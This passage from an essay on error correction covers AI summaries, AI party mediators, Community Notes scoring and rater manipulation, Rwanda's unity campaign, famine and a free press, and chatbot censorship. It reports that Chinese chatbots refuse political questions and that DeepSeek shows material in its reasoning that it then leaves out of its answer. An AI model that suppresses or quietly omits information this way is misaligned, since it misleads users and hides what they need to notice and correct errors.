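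The random groups show that group size did not cause the gaps, but they can't rule out a fault in the judge model. If the model tends to give unusual opinions low scores even when a summary covers them, its scores would show a gap even for a fair summary. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with human ratings, which is much better than the general-purpose language models that the researchers tried as judges, but far from perfect. The researchers also did not test summaries written by people, and a person with 1,000 letters to read might leave out even more.

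### Swiss parties and their press releases

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses a Swiss simulation to test whether AI-written statements could reflect the range of opinion inside a political party better than the party's own human-written press releases.

The project created AI agents to represent 138 Swiss lawmakers, based on their votes, speeches and other records from 2003 to 2023. For 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, another language model acted as mediator within each party. It drafted statements of at most 200 tokens (word fragments), the agents criticized them, and it revised them over five rounds. Gudiño-Rosero sorted each party's lawmakers into factions by how they had voted. A statement covered a faction if the faction's agents gave it an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5 for representing their views. Every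 faction counted equally, regardless of size.

The second column of the table shows how often the AI statement covered more factions than the press release by a statistically clear margin. The third shows how closely the agents' ratings of press releases matched ratings based on the same lawmakers' actual speeches about the proposals, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Party | AI statement clearly better | Match with speeches |
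|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats (SP) | 10 of 12 proposals | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| The Liberals (FDP) | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre (Die Mitte) | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party (SVP) | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party (EVP) | 3 of 7 | not given |

The AI statements were clearly better in 47 of the 62 cases, despite their length limit. When Gudiño-Rosero based the ratings on speeches instead of the older records, the AI's advantage mostly remained, but for the Liberals it fell to three of seven proposals.

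The comparison was uneven, however, because the mediator revised its statements in response to the agents that would rate them, while the parties' press officers had no such feedback. Press releases also serve a different purpose, which is to persuade voters and present a united party. No real lawmakers rated the statements, and the low figures for the Centre and the People's Party mean that their agents poorly predicted what those lawmakers later said. Simulated groups may also agree too easily, a problem that *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports in its title.

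The Swiss results are compatible with DeliberationBank's because the two studies make different comparisons. DeliberationBank compares minority with majority views in the same AI summary, while the Swiss study compares AI statements with human ones. An AI summary can represent minority views less well than majority views and still represent them better than the document it replaces. Whether a town gains from using one therefore depends on what its council would otherwise read. An AI summary may well be an improvement on a press release from the mayor's office, but if someone would otherwise read the residents' own letters, the summary may leave out an important one.

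Even a statement that covers every faction can hide disagreement from outsiders. On a proposed climate fund, the AI's statement for the Centre included arguments that the party's press release had left out, such as the pressure on cantons and local authorities. But it presented them all as reasons why "we" oppose the fund, so a reader could not tell which members had doubts or how serious those doubts were. Gudiño-Rosero recommends that future versions state the party's position and then list the points on which its lawmakers disagree. The town's statement could then support the wells and add that three residents beside the landfill report a solvent smell that nobody has investigated. Gudiño-Rosero has not yet tested whether statements in that form would still satisfy as many factions.

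## Agreement as a test of quality: Community Notes

An AI mediator looks for wording that people will endorse, and Community Notes on X similarly uses endorsement to decide which corrections the public sees. Contributors write short notes about posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes. A note appears under the post only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. The notes that appear are mostly accurate, but a true correction can stay hidden because one political camp rejects it. The program's rules may also have discouraged some contributors from disagreeing.

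### How the score works

Contributors can rate a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core formula:

rating = μ + h + i + f × g

- μ is the global mean, the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
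- h is the rater intercept, which is high for lenient raters and low for strict ones.
- i is the note intercept, the approval that remains after allowing for everything else in the formula.
- f and g place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without asking anyone about politics. It also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for intercepts as for viewpoint factors, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can and attributes only the rest to the note itself. X displays a note if its intercept reaches 0.40 and, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), its viewpoint factor is between −0.5 and 0.5.

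For example, suppose two notes about the town's wells have ten ratings each. The savers, who want lower bills, have a viewpoint of +1, and the skeptics, who distrust the developers, have a viewpoint of −1. All raters are equally strict, so h is 0. The global mean is 0.17, the value Truong and colleagues obtained from X's full data.

| | Savers' note | Shared note |
|---|---|---|
| Savers who found it helpful | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
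| Skeptics who found it helpful | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Viewpoint factor (g) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note intercept (i) | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Displayed | No | Yes |

For the savers' note, the formula has to produce 1 for savers and 0 for skeptics:

- 0.17 + i + g = 1
- 0.17 + i − g = 0

Adding the equations and halving the result gives i = 0.33 and g = 0.50. The shared note has the same average in both camps, so g = 0 and i = 0.80 − 0.17 = 0.63. The penalties would lower both intercepts somewhat without changing which note appears.

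In this simplified version, the intercept is the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.17. The size of each camp makes no difference, so if 800 savers approved of the savers' note instead of eight, its intercept would still be 0.33. A note that every saver finds helpful needs approval from about 14 percent of the skeptics to reach 0.40. The rule prevents a large camp from outvoting a small one, but it lets either camp keep a note hidden.

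### Accurate notes, displayed and hidden

The evidence about displayed notes is largely favorable. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the program at X, summarize several outside studies in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One study found that 97 percent of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Another found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared, and a third found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 62 percent. Notes also roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete a misleading post. In a further study, people trusted fact-checks with an explanation specific to the post more than generic warnings.

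Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, while one attached after 48 hours cuts them by less than a tenth. Truong and colleagues are more cautious about the overall effect, because studies disagree about how much notes reduce engagement soon after a post appears, when most people see it.

These studies can't show how many accurate notes never appeared. According to figures cited by Truong and colleagues, X displayed 8.3 percent of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. CCDH (2024), a group that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, reported that users were not seeing 74 percent of the accurate notes in its sample. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Spokesman-Review, found that 209 of 229 misleading election posts with proposed notes never displayed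 one. Keith Coleman, who runs the program, replied in Fortune (2024) that a high bar keeps notes effective and trusted by people with different perspectives.

Many notes stay hidden because too few people have rated them. Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs ten ratings to be displayed, and that 54 percent of the undecided notes had fewer. A note about three smelly garden wells would probably stay hidden for this reason, even if nobody objected to it.

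Hiding notes may also reduce the supply of future ones. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that having a note published leads a contributor to write more. It compared contributors whose notes fell just above or just below the publication threshold, so the difference is less likely to arise because published contributors were keener to begin with. The program may therefore gradually lose contributors who specialize in divisive subjects, because their notes seldom appear.

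### When contributors' standing depends on agreement

In September 2022, Twitter (now X) began to use agreement to judge contributors as well as notes. Contributors' standing rose when their ratings matched a note's final status and fell when they did not. New contributors had to build a good record before they could write notes, and writers lost that ability if at least three of their last five notes ended up rated not helpful.

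The rule was meant to favor reliable contributors, but it also gave people a reason to predict the outcome instead of saying what they thought. Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs of this in the public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023. That data doesn't include the viewpoint factors, so the researchers reconstructed those factors week by week with the platform's published code. They called the larger cluster of raters the majority and the smaller one the minority, and split the data at October 1, 2022.

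| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Minority raters' average distance from the center | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between viewpoint alignment and ratings | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became "helpful" | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became "helpful" | 6.2% | 19.9% |

The correlation comes from 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change. Whether a rater and a note were on the same side strongly predicted the rating before the change, but predicted it much less well afterward. The estimates of minority raters' distance from the center are less precise, and their plausible ranges overlap.

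Notes on controversial topics appeared under posts at least as often as before. Their success rate doubled, partly because the platform relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, but the rate for other topics tripled. Among posts that received new notes, the share on controversial topics fell by 3.4 percentage points. Among people active before the change, minority raters cut the share of their ratings given to controversial notes by 7.5 points relative to majority raters. They did not rate fewer notes overall, so they apparently moved toward subjects on which agreement was easier.

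The results for controversial topics depend on how the researchers sorted the notes. Their main method left 64 percent of notes without a topic, and its topics matched those assigned by two language models for only about 11 percent of the notes that both methods could classify. They also counted the rivalry between the soccer players Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo as controversial, but not climate change. When they used the language models instead, controversial notes did even worse relative to others. They found the same pattern when they defined controversial notes as those with the most extreme viewpoint factors. That test is partly circular, because the formula gives extreme factors to notes on which the camps disagree, and disagreement keeps notes hidden.

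### New users and other explanations

The minority could have shrunk because different people joined. To check, Alimohammadi and colleagues compared users who were already rating before October 2022 with those who joined in the following three months. Between the end of 2022 and the completion of the rollout, the minority side fell from 31.4 to 24.8 percent of the early users, but only from 50.3 to 49.5 percent of the new ones. With a newer version of the platform's code, the minority's share fell less among early users, from 30.8 to 27.8 percent, and rose slightly among new ones.

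So an influx of newcomers can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison is also a problem for the researchers' account. New users faced the same rule, and they had the most to gain from matching the outcome because they still had to earn the ability to write. If the rule makes people conform, they should have conformed too. They may have conformed from the start, which would leave no change to detect, but about half of them were on the minority side.

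Three other events at nearly the same time could each have changed who rated notes and what they rated. Twitter made notes visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022, Elon Musk bought the company later that month, and the midterm elections followed in November. The viewpoint scale is also relative, so a large number of new raters can move an old rater's position even if that person behaves as before. The formula's errors in predicting the next week's ratings rose by 76 percent after the change. Alimohammadi and colleagues take this as a further sign of strategic rating, but a more varied group of raters could also have caused it.

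Even if early users did change their behavior, they may have changed it for the better. Raters will look less partisan in these data whether they stop marking down every note from the other side or give up correct objections to protect a good record. The researchers could not distinguish these cases because they had no independent measure of which notes were accurate. The rule clearly encourages conformity, and the results make it plausible that conformity occurred, but they don't establish how much accurate dissent the program lost.

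Their mathematical model shows what conformity would do to the scores. A contributor's rating is a compromise:

rating given = w × own opinion + (1 − w) × expected outcome

where w is the weight on the person's own opinion. Someone who would privately score a note 0.9 but expects an outcome of 0.2, and who puts a weight of 0.6 on that private opinion, reports 0.62. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that when contributors behave this way, the intercepts of some notes settle on the wrong values however many people rate them. The contributors are all leaning toward the same guess, so their errors no longer cancel.

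### Judging raters by consistency

As an alternative, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose behavior is predictable. Their method first fits the usual formula and measures how far each of a person's ratings falls from the formula's prediction. It then fits the formula again, weighting each person by

1 / (average squared error)

If one rater is typically off by 0.1 and another by 0.5, their weights are 1/0.01 = 100 and 1/0.25 = 4, so the steadier rater counts 25 times as much. A minority rater who regularly disagrees with the majority doesn't lose weight for it, because the formula's predictions for that rater already include the disagreement.

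On data from July 2023 to June 2024, this method predicted the following week's ratings with an average error 5.7 percent lower and a median error 28 percent lower than the platform's own method. Better predictions could also let the platform display a note after fewer ratings. But the researchers leave open whether contributors would rate more honestly under the new method.

Predictability is also an imperfect sign of good judgment. The formula would give a large weight to someone who always votes with one party, and might give a small one to a contributor whose rare knowledge makes their ratings hard to predict. The landfill residents would keep their influence if their ratings were unpredictable only on groundwater, but a chemist who kept finding mistakes that everyone else had missed would lose influence. The proposal removes the direct penalty for belonging to a minority, but it doesn't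 protect every kind of useful dissent.

### How many raters it takes to hide a note

Requiring agreement also makes it easy for people to hide a note. Truong and colleagues measured this danger with simulated raters and notes, so that they would know which notes were really helpful. Each of their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread as unevenly as on X.

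In an ideal test where everyone rated every note, the algorithm hid only 1.3 percent of helpful notes. When ratings were realistically sparse and no raters were dishonest, it hid 30 to 40 percent under favorable conditions, and more than 80 percent when raters differed greatly in how lenient they were.

The researchers then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12 percent of raters did this consistently, the algorithm displayed no helpful notes. Raters who targeted only one side's notes could hide at least 90 percent of that side's helpful notes. This took between 5 and 19 percent of all raters, depending on how polarized the others were. Notes from the other side were largely unaffected.

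X's algorithm filters out such behavior by ignoring anyone whose ratings match the final outcomes less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, this worked well while there were few dishonest raters. Once there were enough of them to change the outcomes, their ratings matched and the filter no longer excluded them. A filter based on agreement can therefore exclude a lone honest dissenter but miss an organized dishonest group.

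Organized attempts to sway note ratings do happen. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose operator asked them to rate a note as not helpful. The note was on display at the time and was no longer displayed about a day later, though the timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least 20 similar requests by this channel and another.

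Five percent of X's 1.3 million raters would be 65,000 people, which is a lot to organize, but a much smaller group could supply 5 percent of the ratings by rating constantly. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) examined 184 million ratings in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* and found that a fifth of raters had given about 80 percent of them. They also estimated each rater's political leaning, using notes on posts by known Republicans and Democrats. The most active tenth of raters were the most polarized and leaned Republican overall.

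Nudo and colleagues reran the published algorithm without the ratings of the most active people. Leaving out just ten raters hid 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes, or 3 percent. When they left out 10,000, about 0.8 percent of all raters, the new set of notes marked "not helpful" overlapped with the original by only 69 percent. These results show how much the program depends on a few people, but not that those people suppress anything. The ten raters' contributions had helped to keep the 4,587 notes on display.

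### AI note writers and other platforms

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that write notes, while people still do the rating. Miller and colleagues describe how X admits them. A new AI writer must first pass checks on its 50 most recent notes, which test whether the links work, whether the language is abusive and whether a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate:

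(notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes with enough ratings

A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. Human writers average about 1.4 percent by a similar measure.

Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86 percent since Community Notes opened to them. In June 2026, X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52 percent of displayed notes while using only 22 percent of contributors' ratings. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had only AI-written notes, and many of those posts might otherwise have gone uncorrected.

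The Community Writer achieves this partly by avoiding notes that are likely to fail. One model predicts which posts will end up with a displayed note, others reject weak drafts, and another uses incoming ratings to delete notes that are unlikely to be displayed. This saves contributors' time, but the models learn from past ratings, so they may steer the program away from subjects on which the camps have always disagreed. Nobody would then see a failed note, because the program would never have written it. Miller and colleagues do not report how many accurate notes the filters discard.

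Relying on one main writer also makes displayed notes more likely to share the same mistakes. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. DiResta, who researches election rumors, runs a smaller AI writer and approves each note before submitting it. Many local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official has already published.

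Other platforms have copied the basic design. In the United States, Meta uses notes instead of outside fact-checkers on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its contributors can't change a rating once they have given it, according to the guide *Facebook Community Notes*, so someone who rejects a note and then sees better evidence can't correct the mistake. TikTok has a similar program called Footnotes. According to Truong and colleagues, Meta published about 6 percent of its early notes, and neither company releases the data outsiders would need to repeat the studies done on X.

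### When one camp rejects a true correction

A false rumor about the June 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary shows what can happen when one side does not want to accept a correction. Posts on X claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes, none of them for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative. PolitiFact traced the claim to a delay at the Associated Press, whose system recorded new votes for one group of candidates a minute before those for Pratt's group. Over the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

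In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes correctly labeled the claim false, and many cited the county's own results. By June 10, X had displayed none of the 60. Most had plenty of ratings, but the raters disagreed, even though a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration had also called the claim false.

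Many people noticed this error and said so, but their correction went unheard. Usefully, the rule also hid eight notes defending the rumor. But hiding notes on both sides of a factual question leaves the original post unchallenged, so in practice the rule favored whoever had posted first.

One case can't show how often this happens, and DiResta chose it because the program had failed. DiResta supports Community Notes as a complement to professional fact-checking and considers it effective against scams, fake images and miracle cures, which no political camp has a stake in defending. AI note writers face the same difficulty. At least 13 of the Los Angeles notes came from bots, and in DiResta's later experience, accurate, neutrally worded notes on partisan subjects often don't appear. A bot that wrote only true notes about the Los Angeles rumor would have a hit rate of zero, and X would deny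 it access to the larger lists of posts that need notes.

X could treat whether people agree and whether a claim is true as separate questions. For example, it might show a link to the county's results under a disputed post and state that contributors disagree about the accompanying note. Readers would then know that a correction existed and could check it. In the town, a laboratory report on the groundwater would be available to everyone, including the people who had voted it unhelpful.

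## Whole societies: engineered unity and the loss of bad news

The landfill residents have other places to turn if the council and its software both ignore them. A reporter could print their story, a rival candidate could campaign on it, a court could order a test, and a university chemist could sample the groundwater. The reporter, the candidate and the chemist all gain from finding a mistake, so they have a reason to look for one even if they have nothing against the council and everyone else is content. A society may therefore combine goodwill with error correction more easily than a committee can, provided its institutions are free to report bad news, which governments that build unity on purpose don't always allow.

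### Rwanda's national identity

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed more than 70 percent of the country's Tutsi minority. The Tutsi-led Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF) took power that July and still governs, under President Paul Kagame. It set out to replace ethnic identities with a national one. *Erasing Ethnicity?* (Blouin and Mukand, 2019) describes how the government rewrote textbooks, required neighbors to work together on a public project once a month, dropped ethnic terms from the census and outlawed mentioning ethnicity in public discourse. The party has informants in the villages, and a law against "genocide ideology" covers incitement to kill but also vaguer offenses such as "stirring up ill feelings".

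Critics of the program say that Rwandans only pretend to get along. Blouin and Mukand tested this in 2013 and 2014 by comparing 438 farmers from 52 villages, some of which could not receive the state station, Radio Rwanda, because hills blocked its signal. The same laws applied everywhere, so differences between villages with and without a signal should reflect the broadcasts rather than fear of the police.

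One measure looked like a memory test. Farmers saw photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men, heard a neutral statement about each, and later had to match a statement to a face. When someone who pays no attention to ethnicity answers wrongly, they will pick a man from the same group as the correct one about 43 percent of the time, because three of the seven wrong faces belong to that group. The farmers averaged 86 percent, so most of them were sorting the men by ethnicity.

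| Measure | Villages with a Radio Rwanda signal |
|---|---|
| Memory errors that confused two men of the same ethnicity | 10 to 13 percentage points lower |
| Preferred work partners from the other ethnic group | 15.6 percentage points higher |
| Stated trust in the other group, on a four-point scale | 0.25 points higher |
| Money entrusted in private to someone from the other group | 47% higher |

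Farmers also made some of their decisions about money in public. In areas without a signal, people entrusted over 25 percent more in public than in private, which suggests they were displaying trust they didn't feel. In areas with a signal, the two amounts were about the same, so the broadcasts seem to have changed what people felt as well as what they showed. However, only 92 of the private decisions involved partners from different groups.

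Blouin and Mukand also checked whether farmers reported broken contracts to the authorities or to others in the village, and found no difference between villages with and without a signal. This is rare evidence about whether people speak up during a real campaign for unity, and it favors the optimists, although reporting a broken contract is much safer than complaining about the government.

Few journalists, activists or opposition members in Rwanda dare to criticize the government publicly, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Rwanda* (2026). The blogger Aimable Karasira had spoken about losing relatives both to Hutu extremists and to the RPF. In September 2025, after more than four years in jail, he received a five-year sentence for inciting "divisionism". Prosecutors had asked for 30 years. H24info's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that he died in prison in May 2026, on the day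 of his release.

Other cases are still open. Human Rights Watch's *Two More Journalists Arrested in Rwanda* (2026) describes charges against two people who had reported on an unofficial detention center in the capital. *Rwanda opposition leader Ingabire says she's physically unfit for trial* (Ssuuna, 2026) reports that Victoire Ingabire, who is accused of plotting unrest, came to court after a year in detention. She calls the charges baseless and political.

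Karasira's case shows how a campaign for unity can block correction. If the governing party's soldiers killed civilians, Rwanda has a crime to investigate, but mentioning it reopens the division the government is trying to close. A ban on divisive speech covers true accusations as well as false ones.

The ban on ethnic categories can also keep people from noticing problems. Blouin and Mukand could not ask farmers whether they were Hutu or Tutsi, so they identified Tutsi by their eligibility for a fund for genocide survivors. Anyone who wanted to know whether one group gets worse schools or fewer jobs would face the same obstacle. *Post-genocide identity politics in Rwanda* (Hintjens, 2008) argues that poor people's identity politics differs from the racial mobilization that led to genocide, and that governments should not repress it for the sake of nation building.

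The government's defenders can point to what it has prevented. Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom, credits it with maintaining stability and economic growth while condemning its surveillance, torture and suspected assassinations of exiles. After a genocide, a government has a strong reason to restrict incitement, but that reason doesn't justify restricting reports about a detention center.

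### A radio drama that made dissent acceptable

Another Rwandan experiment suggests that a reconciliation program can make people more outspoken. In *Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution*, Paluck and Green studied a nongovernmental organization's radio soap opera about two feuding communities, in which the heroes defy the leaders who stir up the violence. The researchers grouped 14 sites, each with about 40 participants, into similar pairs. In each pair, one site chosen at random heard this drama for a year, and the other heard a drama about health.

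At the end of the year, 80 percent of participants told an interviewer in private that there was mistrust in their community, regardless of which drama they had heard. But in group discussions, over 60 percent of the comments from listeners to the health drama denied any mistrust, compared with fewer than 20 percent from listeners to the reconciliation drama. Genocide survivors, however, spoke openly about mistrust whichever drama they had heard.

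An official who attended only the discussions among the health program's listeners would have concluded that reconciliation was going well. The reconciliation drama had made people more willing to admit their mistrust, though it hadn't reduced it. Its listeners were also more likely to agree that they should speak up when they disagree. An effect of that size would raise a 30 percent chance of strong agreement to 40 percent.

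*Reducing intergroup prejudice and conflict using the media* (2009), which reports on the same drama, found changes in norms and behavior concerning trust, empathy, cooperation and open dissent. So one program can encourage both cooperation and dissent. But the drama's writers intended it to do both, and 56 percent of the episodes showed someone disagreeing with authorities or peers. The results don't show that reconciliation leads people to speak freely when it isn't designed to.

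### Football victories

Football can bring a nation together without anyone punishing dissent. Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2019), in *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences*, compared people in sub-Saharan Africa whom pollsters happened to interview shortly before or shortly after a match by their national team. The researchers later fixed some errors in the data, and Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante (2024), in *Correction to "Building Nations through Shared Experiences"*, give revised results:

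| Outcome | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying with one's ethnic group over the nation, after a victory | 37% lower | 29% lower |
| Trusting other ethnic groups, after a victory | 30% higher | 30% higher |
| Conflict events, after narrowly qualifying for the Africa Cup of Nations | 9% lower | 8% lower |

The 29 percent drop is about four percentage points, because few people put their ethnic group first to begin with. Friendly matches had no detectable effect. Draws in official matches may have nearly as large an effect as victories. People did not become measurably more hostile to foreign neighbors after a win, although the common ingroup identity model predicts that an enlarged group will still have outsiders.

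The conflict figure compares countries that narrowly qualified with those that narrowly missed out, over the following 25 weeks. It is less certain than the other figures because it is not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Conflict fell by about 6 percent in areas where the local ethnic groups had little political power and by about 1 percent where they were dominant, though the difference could be due to chance. Less violence is a clear gain for people in the weaker groups, but the study did not measure whether they also complained less about how the dominant groups treated them.

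### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument that reporting bad news saves lives. In his *Morgenthau Memorial Lecture* (1997), he states that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. *Democracies and Famines* (2016) summarizes the reasoning. Reporters alert the public and the government, opposition politicians attack policies that cause hunger, and voters can remove a government that does nothing. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), Sen adds that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort, and that elections and criticism force it to make one.

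Sen's main example of famine without democratic checks is China, where between 23 and 30 million people died from 1958 to 1961 after the failure of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to transform farming and industry. The government kept its disastrous policies for three years because no free press, opposition party or critical parliament pressed it to change them. As ThePrint recounts, Sen contrasts this with India, which has had no substantial famine since independence.

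According to Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, local officials competed to report huge harvests that matched Mao's hopes. The central government did not recognize how widespread the famine was, or organize systematic relief, until two years after it began.

China was not short of food overall. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* estimates that production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed to survive, and that regions producing more food per person had higher death rates. It attributes this to central planning that could not easily collect new information or respond to it. Suppose two counties each need 100 tons of grain. The planners expect one to grow 200 tons and the other 120, and they fix their collections in advance to leave each with exactly 100. Then the harvest falls by a fifth everywhere:

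| | Productive county | Poorer county |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Planned collection | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 160 | 96 |
| Left for residents | 60 | 76 |

The two counties together grew 256 tons and needed only 200, yet both went hungry, and the better farmers suffered more. An honest report that reached the planners in time could have prevented the hunger.

But a report helps only if someone acts on it. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) argues from state archives that the Great Leap's failure was quickly evident and that officials deliberately ignored it. The best-known critic was the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, who wrote to Mao about the campaign's problems in July 1959. Mao removed him from office and began a purge of people with similar views. On this evidence, the failure to heed bad news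 was as bad as the failure to notice it, and the purge discouraged others from speaking up.

Critics question how general Sen's claim is. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) tests it against a famine in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, when India had elections and independent newspapers. Sen's claim covers only "substantial" famines, so whether such cases refute it depends on where one sets that threshold. Democracies also differ from dictatorships in other ways that affect hunger, such as wealth.

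Sen himself identified another limit, which is that a free press and elections are good at stopping a sudden disaster that makes news but much less good at correcting a lasting one that people have grown used to. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen noted that India's ordinary death rate was about 12 per thousand people a year, while China's was about 7. In a population of 781 million, that difference amounts to 3.9 million extra deaths a year, so every eight years it killed more people in India than the famine had killed in China.

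### Cohesion and coercion

These cases don't show that goodwill by itself makes a society unresponsive to bad news. Peng did not fall silent to protect a friendship, and the officials who exaggerated harvests wanted to advance their careers and feared punishment. The football study is the clearest case of cohesion without coercion, but it did not measure error correction. Rwanda has both cohesion and coercion, and the radio study can separate them only because the radio signal varied while the laws did not.

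That study also suggests that coercion changes what people say but leaves their private opinions in place, so an anonymous survey or a secret ballot can still reveal them. Persuasion can change the opinions themselves, leaving no hidden disagreement to reveal. A society is better off when people stop believing that their neighbors are dangerous because of their ethnicity. But if a government persuaded people just as thoroughly that nobody was starving, the mistake might be harder to correct than one kept in place by fear.

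Unity can also become the reason for coercion. A government that treats national harmony as its main achievement will more easily see a critic as a saboteur, and Rwanda's divisionism cases fit this pattern. Much smaller institutions could make the same mistake. If the town council came to see its agreement on the wells as fragile, it might refuse to let the landfill residents put their concern on the agenda.

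### Chatbots under China's content rules

China forces AI services to restrict content in the name of unity. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit false information and incitement to ethnic hatred, but also content that undermines national unity and social stability, which could include an accurate report of a protest.

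A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should test their models. Each company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. Companies therefore need models that give acceptable answers to political questions instead of blocking them all.

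In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to give shorter answers and were more often inaccurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Companies may not have programmed all of these failures, because models trained on censored text also lack the information it leaves out. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

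Other research shows that a model can leave out information it has. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara gave DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its displayed reasoning with its final answers. Material about government accountability and public mobilization often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Unlike a refusal, which reveals that the subject is sensitive, a smooth but incomplete answer gives the user no reason to look further. Neither study measured what Chinese users believe as a result, or whether the omissions have delayed the correction of any official mistake.

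### When one operator sets the standard

An AI company in a democracy can also set one standard for millions of conversations, though no law punishes users for objecting. Suppose a few residents in each of 100 towns complain about a smelly well, and each town hires its own mediator, who has a 50 percent chance of dropping the complaint. About 50 complaints will survive, and a state official who reads the towns' reports will notice the pattern. Now suppose all 100 towns use the same AI mediator, and there is a 50 percent chance that its design makes it drop every such complaint. The average number of surviving complaints is still 50, but the chance that the official sees none rises from almost zero to 50 percent.

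The loss would also be hard to detect. Blouin and Mukand could establish Radio Rwanda's slant by having an assistant listen for four weeks, because a station broadcasts the same program to everyone. A chatbot gives each user a different answer in private, so outsiders have to ask many questions many times to find what it leaves out. However, a central operator that learns of a bad rule can fix it everywhere at once, which 100 separate mediators could not do.

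Using several competing systems would reduce the risk that a complaint goes entirely unreported. If the towns were divided among four AI mediators, each with an independent 50 percent chance of dropping the complaint, all four would drop it only about 6 percent of the time. But this protection depends on the systems omitting different things. DeepSeek and Baidu are competitors, yet both refused about a third of Pan and Xu's questions because both must follow the same rules. Even without a common censor, companies could build systems that miss the same problems if they train their models on much the same text or hire people with similar views. Competition could also weaken cohesion if each political camp chose the system that flattered it.

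People also have to use the alternatives. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship. Access alone did little, because most students did not look for blocked news. But temporarily encouraging students to read foreign news outlets led to a lasting increase in how much foreign news they read. A choice of AI mediators might likewise do little for the landfill residents unless someone had a reason to compare what each one left out.

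## How to test a system for suppressing legitimate disagreement

People in a town may stop complaining and say they are satisfied either because the town has answered its critics or because it has lost track of them. Enríquez and colleagues warn that users may prefer validation to challenge, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of a system for public debate. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups choose a city to host a sporting event. About three-quarters missed the best city, yet participants generally felt they had done well.

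A council therefore needs tests that don't depend on whether people are happy. It also needs to test each step of error correction separately, because a system can help with one step and harm another.

| Step | Test | What it detects | What it misses | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
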